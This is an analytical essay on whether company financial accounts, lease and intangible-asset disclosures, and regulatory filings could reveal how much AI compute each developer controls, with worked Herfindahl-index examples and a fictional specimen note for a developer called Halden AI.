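Governments are interested in compute because it is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AI chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Regulators need to know how much compute each organisation has, because the amount shows who could train a frontier model, and where it is, because the location determines which government can inspect the chips. They also need to know when new chips will be available, which gives some warning of future capacity, and how they are used, because a company that is building a stronger model raises different concerns from one that is only serving customers.

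In October 2023 an American executive order required companies to report to the government the location and total computing power of large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues warned that knowing who owns the chips would be of limited use to a regulator, because most AI development happens on chips that developers rent from a few large cloud providers.

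More recent writers want more detail on how compute is used. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that the public needs training-compute figures to work out how much of AI's progress comes from extra compute and how much from better methods. Extra compute requires chip factories and power plants that take years to build, while better methods could arrive much faster. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to disclose how much compute they spend on making models more capable, so that outsiders could verify a promise to slow down.

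### Three developers with the same chips

Suppose three developers each use 10,000 identical chips and have no other compute. Developer A bought its chips two years ago for $30,000 each. This price is realistic, since AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A depreciates its $300 million of chips over five years, so their carrying amount is now $180 million.

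Developer B has just begun a three-year lease at a fixed $2 per chip-hour, or $175.2 million a year. With payments at the end of each year and an interest rate of 7 per cent, it records a right-of-use asset of about $460 million. Developer C gets its chips through a service contract and records no asset.

| Developer | Share of the chips | Recorded asset | Share of recorded assets |
|---|---|---|---|
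| A, which owns | 33.3% | $180 million | 28.1% |
| B, which leases | 33.3% | $460 million | 71.9% |
| C, which buys a service | 33.3% | None | 0% |

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. A single organisation with everything gives 10,000, and many small ones give a figure close to zero. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. For the chips themselves, the index is:

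$$3 \times \left(\frac{100}{3}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}333$$

For the recorded assets, it is:

$$28.1^2 + 71.9^2 + 0^2 \approx 5{,}960$$

Anyone relying on the balance sheets would conclude that B dominates the industry and that C has no compute. Switching between IFRS and US GAAP would hardly change that conclusion. After the first year of B's lease, the index would be about 5,960 under IFRS and, if the lease is an operating lease, about 6,015 under US GAAP.

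The balance-sheet index can also be too low. If A had 26,000 chips, B had 10,000 and C didn't exist, A would command 72 per cent of the chips and the true index would be about 5,990. But A would record $468 million, almost the same as B's $460 million, so the balance-sheet index would be about 5,000. Marking the index down by a standard amount therefore wouldn't correct it.

### Which notes would repair the comparison?

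The notes to the accounts could get an outsider much closer to the right answer, provided they separated chips from everything else.

| Developer | Figure needed from the notes | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Original cost of the chips, before depreciation | $300 million ÷ $30,000 = 10,000 chips |
| B | Yearly lease payments for chips | $175.2 million ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) = 10,000 chips |
| C | Yearly cost of computing services, here at $2.50 per chip-hour | $219 million ÷ ($2.50 × 8,760 hours) = 10,000 chips |

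Paragraph 73 of IAS 16 already requires companies to disclose the original cost of each class of equipment, and US GAAP requires them to disclose balances for the major classes. However, A might group its chips with all its other computers. Both sets of rules also require B to disclose what it pays for leases, but B can combine its chip leases with its building leases. C's figure is the hardest to get, because neither set of rules has a general requirement to disclose spending on computing services. Anthropic does publish its compute and infrastructure expense.

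In this example, expenses measure concentration better than assets do. Under US GAAP, A would record $60 million of depreciation for the year, B $175.2 million of lease cost and C $219 million of service fees. A Herfindahl index based on these amounts would be about 3,990, much closer to the true 3,333, and the IFRS figure would be almost identical. A still looks too small, partly because it bought its chips outright and partly because its depreciation excludes the electricity and buildings that C's supplier includes in its price.

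All three calculations in the table also depend on a price that the accounts don't normally give. If each developer instead disclosed the number and type of chips it could use on the reporting date, however it obtained them, nobody would need the price.

### Turning money into compute

Researchers already convert spending into chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on cloud computing at the end of 2024, at about $1.95 an hour for the equivalent of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The number of H100-equivalents was therefore:

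$$\frac{3{,}580{,}000{,}000}{1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 210{,}000$$

Neither the spending rate nor the price is certain, so the 90 per cent range runs from 145,000 to 298,000.

For OpenAI, Epoch AI was able to compare this method with one based on the electrical power that OpenAI says its computers use. The two estimates for the end of 2025 are close, at 1.64 million H100-equivalents from spending and 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is about a third higher, at 506,000 compared with 384,000. It is hard to estimate how much compute a fast-growing company has at the end of a year from its spending over the whole year.

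The two methods' results differ more for Anthropic in 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute, about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI, but according to an OpenAI memo to investors, it had about three-quarters as much data-centre power. If Anthropic's fleet grew at a constant percentage rate from 209,000 H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's year-end estimate of 1.19 million, it averaged about 560,000 over the year. The $6.8 billion would be roughly $1.38 an hour for each H100-equivalent, well below the 2024 price. Perhaps Anthropic's chips were very cheap, or most of them arrived late in the year, or the memo overstated its capacity.

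Accounting differences add to the confusion. When cloud providers sell access to the two companies' models, Anthropic pays for the compute and counts all the revenue as its own. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20 per cent share of the revenue and didn't pay for the compute. Epoch AI thinks including or excluding such compute could change its estimates by around 10 to 25 per cent.

Chip prices also vary over time and between buyers. A one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024. If B had signed at $3, it would have recorded an asset of about $690 million for the same 10,000 chips. Google and Amazon avoid Nvidia's profit margin on the chips they design themselves, so each dollar of their equipment probably represents more computing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates Anthropic's annualised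 spending at close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour, or 1.5 million at $3.

The index also depends on how long a company assumes the chips it owns will last. If A depreciated its chips over three years, their carrying amount would be $100 million and the Herfindahl index for the three developers would rise to about 7,070. If A used six years, the carrying amount would be $200 million and the index would fall to about 5,780. Large companies disagree about how long this equipment lasts. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of some of its own to five and a half.

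Even a direct count of chips is imperfect, because chips aren't identical. Epoch AI converts them to H100 equivalents by their peak speed at one kind of arithmetic, so Google's recent TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. But a chip's actual usefulness depends on the work it does, as Epoch AI cautions in *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

### What published accounts leave out

The largest cloud companies publish their capital spending but not how much of it goes on AI or on chips, as Epoch AI notes in the methodology for its ownership data. Amazon spends the most, but a large minority of that goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Oracle leases its data centres and says the vast majority of its capital spending is on computing equipment. A billion dollars of capital spending at Oracle therefore probably buys more AI chips than a billion at Amazon.

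A corporate group's total also doesn't show how much compute its AI laboratory can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's compute at between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search.

A large company may leave out an important cluster because it isn't material. Under both IFRS and US GAAP, materiality depends on whether the information could influence investors, not on whether it would interest a safety regulator. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $30,000 each costs $3 billion and could train a very capable model, but it would be less than 1 per cent of the $475.6 billion of long-lived assets that Microsoft reported in June 2026.

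Reporting delays matter more for compute than for most assets because compute grows so quickly. OpenAI's computing power, measured in electricity, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a three-month-old figure is about a quarter too low. If a company publishes its audited December accounts each March, then by the time the next set comes out, it has nearly four times as much compute as the old set shows. Worldwide, the new capacity that chipmakers add each quarter doubles every nine months, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You).

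An index built from the accounts of listed developers would leave out OpenAI, which probably used more compute than any other developer at the end of 2025. The index could change sharply when OpenAI listed, even if every developer's compute stayed the same.

Company accounts also miss some state-owned clusters. A listed state-owned group such as China Mobile publishes accounts like any other company, but a ministry or national laboratory may follow separate public-sector rules and include its chips in a total for equipment. A military cluster may be secret. Comparing countries by company accounts would therefore understate the compute in countries where the state owns more of it directly.

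### Where accounts are stronger

Despite these gaps, accounts have advantages that are hard to reproduce. Auditors check the annual figures against contracts, invoices and bank records, and executives who knowingly publish false figures risk lawsuits and prosecution. For this reason, Dean and Larsen want developers to move compute disclosures into their financial reports as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully.

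Accounts also appear on a fixed schedule, even when a developer would rather not disclose anything. Listed companies in the United States file them with machine-readable tags, and the EU requires similar tagging of the main statements that its listed companies prepare under IFRS. A researcher can therefore use a short program to collect figures for right-of-use assets from thousands of companies. But tags cover only the amounts a company reports, so they don't identify chips unless the company gives a separate figure for them. If the company creates its own tag for that figure, a program may not be able to match it with other companies' tags.

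Independent estimates of who owns compute already depend on suppliers' accounts. Epoch AI starts mainly from the revenue that chip companies report and divides it between buyers. It also used capital spending figures to raise its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11 to 13 per cent. Nvidia says in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed meaningfully to its revenue through cloud providers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

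### How direct measures compare

The table compares accounts with more direct ways to measure compute, as they stand in late 2026.

| Measure | What it records | Who sees it | What accounts could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates | Chips by owner and by user | Everyone | Audited spending to check them against |
| EU AI Act | Compute used to train each general-purpose model | EU and national regulators | Current spending and future commitments |
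| California's SB 53 | Whether a model has passed a compute threshold | Everyone sees the safety documents, which need not give the compute figure | Spending on compute |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer's identity, contacts and, if it is privately held, its owners | The state's financial regulator | Spending, commitments and some suppliers |
| Reporting by cloud providers (proposed) | Large compute use by each customer | Regulators | Chips that developers own themselves |
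| Disclosure of compute allocation (voluntary) | Shares of compute that go to different uses | Everyone | The total spending behind the shares |

Of the measures in the table, only independent estimates already let the public calculate a Herfindahl index. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.62 million. These figures give an index of about 2,220, only slightly above the minimum of 2,000 for five organisations. If Google DeepMind's compute were at the top of its estimated range, the index would be about 2,450.

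OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. If both counted as zero, as developer C did, and the other three kept their figures, the index would rise to about 3,800. Actual accounts would not produce exactly this result, because Anthropic records some leases and parent companies report much larger totals. But the calculation shows how far an index can move when two of the three biggest users rent.

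An index for these five laboratories also covers only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that the five together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million. A different group of five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

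Other researchers get very different indexes because they measure different things. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain and industrial policy, gives 1,410 for large-scale cloud infrastructure, 4,174 for the fast memory that AI chips need and about 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only one company makes those machines. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships rather than market shares and gets the equivalent of only 540 for computing and hardware. Weighting companies by revenue would probably give a higher figure, according to the same paper.

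Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies informally and advises against using its figures to study the companies' financial assets. It counts a rented chip only once, under the cloud company rather than the user. The data groups Chinese buyers together and leaves out smuggled chips. It also usually counts a chip from the date when the chip company records the sale, which can be months before anyone can use it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Company accounts are a poor check on these shares because some companies, including Microsoft, assign assets to countries by legal ownership.

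Training compute is much harder to estimate from outside. Bachler reports that estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Ritchie (2026) adds in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of all notable models have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. Developers and a handful of regulators know the figures.

EU regulators are among them. Annex XI of the EU AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document their training compute, and the EU's AI Office can ask for this documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point. Officials have to protect trade secrets, so the public doesn't normally see the figures.

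California and New York set their threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's count includes the original training run, fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A developer that crosses the threshold falls under the law, but the law doesn't require it to publish its operation count. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that developers can redact trade secrets from their reports if they give a justification.

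New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state now defines a large developer by revenue instead of compute. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. That test would have required developers to work out a cost that accounts rarely show separately. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* says that large developers must now file a statement of their identity, contact details and, if privately held, ownership. None of these shows how many chips they command.

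A training total is also a poor measure of capacity. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 290 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while a cluster of 100,000 needs about 29 days. A regulator who sees only the total can't distinguish the two runs, but the owner of the larger cluster could train about ten such models in the time the smaller cluster takes to train one.

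Reports from cloud providers would fill much of this gap. Sastry and colleagues suggest that providers identify their customers and report large compute use to regulators. Providers already have the data, because they often bill by the chip-hour. Their reports would cover developer C and most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but not developers that run their own chips. For those developers, the paper proposes an international registry in which chip producers and sellers would record every transfer of an AI chip. It also warns that a regulator with such detailed information would be an attractive target for spies, which is a reason to keep the most sensitive figures out of public accounts.

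None of the reporting laws gives the public a regular breakdown of what developers do with their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three public measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the company's figures for one week, when safety work took about 6 per cent of research and development compute and research carried out by AI took about 12 per cent. Anthropic's accounts don't separate research compute from the rest, so outsiders can't turn these percentages into dollars or chips.

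Dean and Larsen propose a fuller disclosure, perhaps every two weeks. Each developer would log the chip-hours of every job and sort them into categories such as serving customers, research that makes models more capable, other research and idle time. An outside auditor would check the result. They concede that their basic method could not withstand a developer determined to cheat, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Financial records could provide one of those checks. An auditor could compare the developer's logged hours with its cloud invoices, lease payments and equipment register, and ask about any chips it had paid for but not logged.

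## What would accounting rules have to require, and is that their job?

Developers could publish compute figures in their financial reports, as Dean and Larsen want, without any change to accounting standards. But companies seldom volunteer figures that might help a rival, so outsiders can rely only on what the rules require. A few paragraphs in the existing standards already come close to requiring the right information.

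### What the standards already ask for

A company that recognises intangible assets has to disclose the cost, amortisation and useful lives of each class, and separate the assets it created itself from the rest. Paragraph 119 of IAS 38 gives "recipes, formulae, models, designs and prototypes" as one possible class. A developer could reasonably put its weights there, though the drafters were not thinking of neural networks. Paragraph 122(b) also requires a description, the carrying amount and the remaining amortisation period of any single intangible asset that is material. The developer in the earlier example, which had $433 million of weights at the end of December, would have to describe that model separately if the amount was material.

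If a developer expenses all its training costs, it has no carrying amount to disclose under paragraph 122(b). Paragraph 126 still requires it to disclose its total research and development expense for the year (3.18 billion yuan in Zhipu's case), but that figure combines salaries, data and computing.

Paragraph 128(b) fits most frontier weights almost exactly. It encourages, but doesn't require, companies to briefly describe significant intangible assets that they control but haven't recognised because the assets don't meet the criteria. The description doesn't need to include an amount. The standard also encourages companies to describe fully amortised assets that they still use, such as an old model that still earns money after its 18-month amortisation period.

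Paragraph 122(d) could become important if developers start to borrow against their models. It requires companies to disclose the carrying amount of intangible assets they have pledged to lenders. If a developer had expensed the cost of training, that amount would be zero, even if the pledged weights were the company's most valuable file.

For compute, paragraph 59 of IFRS 16 is the most useful. Under it, a lessee may need to disclose leases it has signed that haven't started. The American rule leaves the company less discretion. Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement* quotes it as requiring information about unstarted leases that "create significant rights and obligations for the lessee". Anthropic's $321.4 billion of unstarted leases is a figure of this kind.

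### A specimen note

Suppose a fictional developer, Halden AI, reports under IFRS and wants to fully describe its models and compute at 31 December 2027. It counts chips in H100-equivalents. Its note to the financial statements might consist of three tables and a few sentences, starting with the models it controls.

| Model | Carrying amount | Remaining amortisation period | Who holds copies |
|---|---|---|---|
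| Halden 4, on sale since July 2027 | $433 million | 12 months | Halden, two cloud providers and one licensee |
| Halden 3, still on sale | None, because Halden expensed the cost in earlier years | Not applicable | Halden and one cloud provider |
| Halden 5, in training | None, because Halden has not yet met the criteria | Not applicable | Halden |

Halden published the weights of a smaller model in March 2027 and no longer controls them, so it leaves that model out. The second table covers the compute Halden was using at the end of the year.

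| Type of right | Chips | Carrying amount | Cost for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | 40,000 | $720 million | $240 million |
| Leased | 100,000 | $3,065 million | $1,855 million |
| Bought as a service | 60,000 | None | $1,314 million |
| Total | 200,000 | $3,785 million | $3,409 million |

Of the $3,409 million, Halden included $1,900 million in research and development expense, $450 million in the cost of Halden 4, and $1,059 million in the cost of serving customers. The third table lists capacity that suppliers have promised but not delivered.

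| Contract | First delivery | Chips | Payments Halden cannot avoid once the supplier delivers | Payments that depend on usage or other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year lease | 2028 | 100,000 | $8,760 million | None |
| Three-year cloud service | 2028 | 50,000 | $2,000 million | $1,285 million |
| Five-year lease, if the supplier finds finance | 2029 | 200,000 | None | $17,520 million |
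| Total | | 350,000 | $10,760 million | $18,805 million |

Halden's balance sheet alone would show neither the 60,000 chips it uses through a service nor the 350,000 on order. The note also separates firm payments from conditional ones, which the published totals for Anthropic combined. If every developer published the second table, anyone could calculate a concentration index without guessing prices.

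Existing IFRS standards require only part of this note.

| Item | Required now? |
|---|---|
| Carrying amount of Halden 4 | Yes, if it is material |
| Description of Halden 3 and Halden 5 | Encouraged only |
| Who holds copies of the weights | No |
| Carrying amounts of owned and leased chips | Yes, but Halden may combine them with similar equipment |
| Cost of computing bought as a service | No general requirement |
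| Leases that have not started | Only as far as readers need the information |
| Commitments to buy computing services | No general requirement |
| Number of chips | No |

Modest amendments would close most of the gaps. The IASB could require the disclosure that paragraph 128(b) now only encourages. It could also extend the rule on commitments to buy equipment to cover long-term computing services, and ask companies to show AI chips as a separate class when they are material.

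Reporting the number of chips would be a bigger departure, because financial statements report mainly amounts of money. But the oil industry offers a precedent: American rules require listed oil and gas producers to report their proved reserves in physical quantities, such as barrels, in unaudited tables that accompany the accounts. The carrying amount of a cluster is a poor guide to how much computing it can do, much as the historical cost of a well is to how much oil is in it.

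The column on copies is the hardest to defend. Investors might want to know that a licensee has the company's main product on its own servers, but anyone trying to steal the product would want to know that too. Halden gives the number of holders without naming them, and a cautious developer might want to disclose even less.

### The IASB's review of IAS 38

The IASB is already reviewing IAS 38, its standard on intangible assets, but its aim is to serve investors, not to help anyone oversee AI. It put the review on its list of future research after a public consultation in 2022 and began collecting evidence in April 2024, according to the IASB's *Cover Paper* (2026). Its objectives, set in May 2025, are to make information about intangibles more useful and to update IAS 38 for newer types of item. It began by studying what readers of accounts need and testing the definition of an intangible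 asset on newer cases, and left disclosure and the broader question of recognition for later.

On 27 January 2026 the IASB discussed which cases to use. Its staff had chosen cloud software and agile software development, in which programmers keep releasing small changes. The staff did not ask the IASB to vote on the choice.

Some of the people the IASB consulted, mainly in Asia and Oceania, wanted AI and data to be separate test cases. They argued that AI systems learn and improve by themselves, so it is hard to tell when one is ready for use. One representative of the companies that prepare accounts thought an AI system might even gain value over time. The IASB's staff replied that self-learning resembles the continual improvement of other software. They also thought AI was changing too quickly to agree on a typical case, and proposed using AI as an example when testing solutions for software.

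Self-learning is a weak reason to give frontier models special treatment, because a released set of weights normally stays the same until the developer trains it again. But the developer of a frontier model may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run, while agile software developers spread their costs over many small releases. A rule that works well for a stream of minor updates might not settle when a frontier developer should start to capitalise costs.

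The staff's consultation also supports the earlier explanation of why MiniMax and Zhipu capitalise so little. Some accounting firms and companies said that developers of AI applications typically expense the costs because they can show technical feasibility and likely benefits only late in the project. A few companies were content with expensing for now but might want to capitalise as their spending grows.

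### What analysts told the board

The IASB discussed its research on readers' needs on 19 May 2026. *Exploring user information needs* (IASB, 2026), a series of staff papers, reports on 22 discussions with share analysts, 17 of them one-to-one. The staff asked some of the analysts about a radical idea in which companies would capitalise everything they spent on developing intangibles. Readers could then recognise a success when amortisation began and a failure when the company wrote the asset off.

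Almost all of these analysts were unenthusiastic about it. Many expected more subjective judgements, weaker audits and less comparable figures. Some said they wouldn't treat the start of amortisation as a sign of success, because managers tend to be optimistic about their own projects. One worried that visible write-offs would penalise companies for taking sensible risks. Analysts already undo some capitalisation by treating the costs as expenses in their own models.

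One analyst disagreed, describing a company that announced a large write-down of older brands it had bought. The write-down showed that the company had underinvested in those brands, and its share price fell sharply. Investors got this signal only because the brands were on the balance sheet. A write-down of a frontier model could be just as informative, but only if the developer had capitalised a large part of the model's cost and tested it for impairment separately from its other assets.

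Two analysts in the research also commented on compute. One complained that companies disclose spending on AI, graphics processors and data centres inconsistently or not at all. The other regarded long-term cloud commitments as "quasi-debt". Two comments are weak evidence of general demand, but the staff cited the lack of information on cloud commitments as an example of an unmet need among readers, and analysts requested clearer disclosure of large commitments, among other improvements. The third table of Halden's note would provide that disclosure.

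Disclosure can go much further, as it does for drugs. Analysts can often forecast the cash from each drug separately because companies and regulators publish trial results, target diseases and patent dates. Technology analysts, by contrast, called research and development spending a "black box". But much of the information about drugs comes from outside the financial statements, and the staff doubted that it belongs in them.

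### Where the review stands

The IASB staff initially preferred to look for serious faults in the recognition rules before working on disclosure. They reasoned that the board might otherwise use extra notes to cover up a fault it should have repaired. Analysts had asked for better disclosure first. On 19 November 2026 the IASB (2026) decided to work on both, largely in parallel.

The board is starting its recognition review by assessing whether the problems people have reported show that the rules aren't working as intended. It has not committed to putting more assets on balance sheets. The disclosure work will focus on four requests from the analysts, who want to connect spending with results, match companies' descriptions of their projects to the figures, compare companies that capitalise differently, and understand the intangible assets that companies do recognise.

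The IASB is also still working on the definition. In July it discussed a model for how customers should account for licences of intellectual property. Its *Cover paper* (2026) from May gives early 2027 as the expected date for decisions on the next steps for the definition and some recognition rules.

None of this will change developers' accounts soon. The IASB has to publish proposals, take comments and give companies time to prepare. It issued IFRS 18 in April 2024, for example, but companies don't have to apply it until January 2027. At that pace, a rule finished in 2028 would first affect accounts for about 2031, and developers will probably have released and replaced several more generations of models by then.

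### The American board's work

In December 2024 the FASB also invited comment on whether its rules for recognising intangibles need to change, and it took responses until the end of May 2025. The software amendment of September 2025 is a separate, narrower change.

Another FASB standard may reveal more about compute. From annual reports for 2027, in most cases, listed American companies will have to split their main expense lines into items such as employee pay, depreciation and amortisation. A developer's research and development expense would then show how much went on salaries and how much on the depreciation of chips it owns. Rented cloud computing has no required category, so it would normally fall into the remainder, which the company only has to describe in words. Readers would therefore learn more about a developer that owns its chips than about one that rents them, although they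 could at least subtract salaries from the total.

US GAAP also requires companies to disclose total research and development expense. Unlike IAS 38, it has no general provision encouraging them to describe assets they control but haven't recognised.

### China's rules on data

China has already tried to make one kind of digital asset, data resources, more visible. Its finance ministry issued rules in August 2023 that took effect on 1 January 2024. IASB staff explain that the rules apply existing Chinese standards, which closely resemble IFRS, without easing the criteria for recognition.

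The rules require more detail about data that companies recognise as assets. A company must report data it bought separately from data it developed, and disclose how much development spending it capitalised and how much it expensed. It may also describe the source, scale, quality and uses of its data, whether or not it has recognised that data.

Fewer than 2 per cent of listed companies (about 100 of some 5,400) recognised data as an asset in 2024. Data made up an average of 1 to 2 per cent of these companies' total assets, and they had mostly generated it themselves. About 30 companies separately reported their spending on developing data. Roughly a quarter of the companies that recognised data as an intangible asset later changed the amount.

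The result suggests that a developer could make its weights or training data visible in its accounts without any change to the recognition criteria, but that few would have much to report. The revisions raise doubts about reliability, although some companies may just have been learning to apply new rules. First-year figures may also understate the rules' eventual effect.

The ministry's aims also differed from an AI regulator's. It wanted to encourage companies to invest in data as well as to inform readers. Companies that hope to impress investors have a reason to report large data assets, but a developer that fears regulation has a reason to make its compute look small. Voluntary disclosure that works for data may therefore fail for compute.

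### Whom the accounts are for

The IASB's Conceptual Framework makes investors, lenders and other creditors the primary readers of accounts because they often can't demand information from a company directly. Regulators and the public may also find accounts useful, but companies do not prepare them primarily for these groups (paragraph 1.10). The IASB describes its standards as a vitally important source of comparable financial information for regulators, but nothing in the Framework gives the IASB a mandate to monitor dangerous technology.

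The IASB would therefore probably reject a proposal to disclose compute purely for safety reasons, and it would be right to. Its members are experts in financial reporting and have no particular skill in judging which clusters are dangerous. If they required disclosures for AI safety, supporters of many other causes would ask for the same treatment, and the notes would become longer and harder for investors to use.

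Few people seem to have proposed using accounting standards to oversee AI. Dean and Larsen come closest, but they don't propose changing what counts as an asset.

Investors have their own reasons to want much of the same information. A shareholder in a company that rents most of its compute, as Anthropic does, needs to know how much capacity a supplier could withdraw within months, how much the company must pay for even if demand falls, and when new capacity will arrive. Halden's second and third tables contain all of this except the notice periods, which would be easy to add.

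Investors and regulators have different interests in details such as a cluster's location. An investor has little reason to care which country the cluster is in unless a law or a war might disrupt its operation, while a regulator may need the address.

### Should more of it be on the balance sheet?

Accountants have argued for decades about whether companies should recognise more of the intangibles they create. Baruch Lev and Feng Gu, in *The End of Accounting* (2016), argue that company accounts have become much less useful to investors, partly because companies expense the research, software and brands that produce their profits. They propose treating many of these investments as assets and adding a separate report on a company's strategic resources, with many facts that are not in dollars. Halden's note is closer to that report than to a larger balance sheet.

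Stephen Penman's *Accounting for Intangible Assets: There is Also an Income Statement* (2009) answers part of this argument. Penman points out that investors can value an asset missing from the balance sheet by looking at the earnings it produces. Coca-Cola's brand is the classic example, since the profits from it appear on the income statement every year whether or not the company records the brand as an asset.

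This works less well for a frontier developer than for Coca-Cola. The developer's revenue comes from models it has already trained, while its expenses include the cost of training the next ones. A loss may mean the business is failing or the next model is very expensive, and investors can't tell which from the income statement alone. Capitalising training costs would help if developers could do it consistently. But the developer in the earlier example could capitalise anything from almost nothing to $800 million for the same model, so reporting training costs separately from the cost of serving customers would probably help investors more.

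In *Accounting for Intangibles* (2008), Douglas Skinner doubts that regulators have a problem to solve. Skinner argues that investors have financed companies rich in intangibles without much difficulty, and that companies can volunteer information when investors want it. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, disagrees about small companies. In a 2025 report that the IASB staff cite, it argues that underreporting intellectual property puts many young companies at a severe disadvantage when they seek finance.

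Anthropic has raised $141 billion, so it doesn't have this difficulty. Recognition might not help a smaller developer either. Several European credit analysts told the IASB staff that they prefer fewer intangible assets on the balance sheet, and that credit analysts tend to ignore them or deduct them from equity. Another analyst said that an intangible asset's recorded value is irrelevant if the company can't sell it.

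The case for recognising more model weights as assets is therefore weak. The amount would depend heavily on managers' judgement and would show neither capability nor value, and many analysts would reverse it in their own spreadsheets. The case for disclosing more about compute is much stronger, because auditors can check the disclosures against suppliers' invoices and contracts. Skinner's reliance on voluntary disclosure looks less convincing here, since some technology analysts told the IASB that companies tend to give details only when these make them look strong.

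The most serious objection to disclosing compute is the need for secrecy. Some technology analysts warned that detailed information about AI projects could weaken a company's competitive position. A rival that knows when a developer will receive 200,000 chips can guess when its next large training run will start. Governments may also want to keep chip delivery schedules from foreign intelligence services.

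Some analysts suggested ways to limit the damage, such as ranges instead of exact amounts, totals for a whole business segment, or extra disclosure only when spending passes a set share of revenue. Ranges would cost surprisingly little accuracy in a measure of concentration. Suppose three developers each report that they have between 100,000 and 200,000 chips. The Herfindahl index is about 3,333 if they are equal. The highest possible figure, with one developer at the top of the range and two at the bottom, is:

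$$50^2 + 25^2 + 25^2 = 3{,}750$$

An outsider would therefore know the index to within about 420 points without learning any developer's exact capacity. Wider ranges would make that estimate less precise, and outsiders would still see when a developer suddenly moved from one range to the next.

### A securities rule or a separate return?

If lawmakers want more information than investors need, they have two options besides accounting rules. They could have the securities regulator require compute disclosures from listed companies, or they could require developers and cloud providers to file a separate return with a government body.

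| | Accounting standard | Securities disclosure rule | Regulatory return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that report under the standard | Mainly listed companies and those about to list | Any developer or cloud provider that the law covers |
| Who sees the figures | Anyone, if the company publishes its accounts | Everyone | The regulator, and the public if the law allows |
| Chip numbers | Unusual, but possible if investors need them | Possible | Possible |
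| Location and use of each cluster | Unlikely | Possible, but risky to publish | Possible |
| Main check on accuracy | Audit | Liability for misleading investors | Inspection and penalties |

A securities rule could be quicker to introduce than a new accounting standard and could require physical quantities, as the rules for oil reserves do. It would also apply to foreign developers that are listed in New York and use IFRS. But it would not cover private companies, including OpenAI until it lists, so a developer could avoid it by staying private.

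Securities rules can also run into legal trouble when they serve aims other than protecting investors. In 2010 the US Congress ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to make listed companies report their use of certain minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and neighbouring countries, because their sale was financing armed groups. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down part of the rule on free-speech grounds, because it made companies describe some of their products as not found to be "conflict free". A requirement to report a number of chips would probably be safer, because the number is a plain fact with no moral judgment attached.

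A regulatory return suits sensitive details better. It could cover private companies, include the location of every large cluster, and be filed monthly. The regulator could keep the details confidential and publish only totals or a concentration index. But outsiders would have to trust the regulator's work. In the United States, a lasting requirement would also probably need an act of Congress, given how easily one president revoked another's reporting order.

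Accounts and returns can also support each other. American banks must file detailed quarterly financial returns based on US GAAP, so supervisors can compare them with the banks' published accounts. In a compute return, developers could similarly reconcile their chips with the equipment, leases and cloud expenses in their accounts. The return could use the accounting definitions of ownership and leasing, but it would also have to cover computing bought as a service. Otherwise, a developer could remove a whole cluster from the return by giving its supplier a right to swap the machines that the supplier could actually use and profit from.
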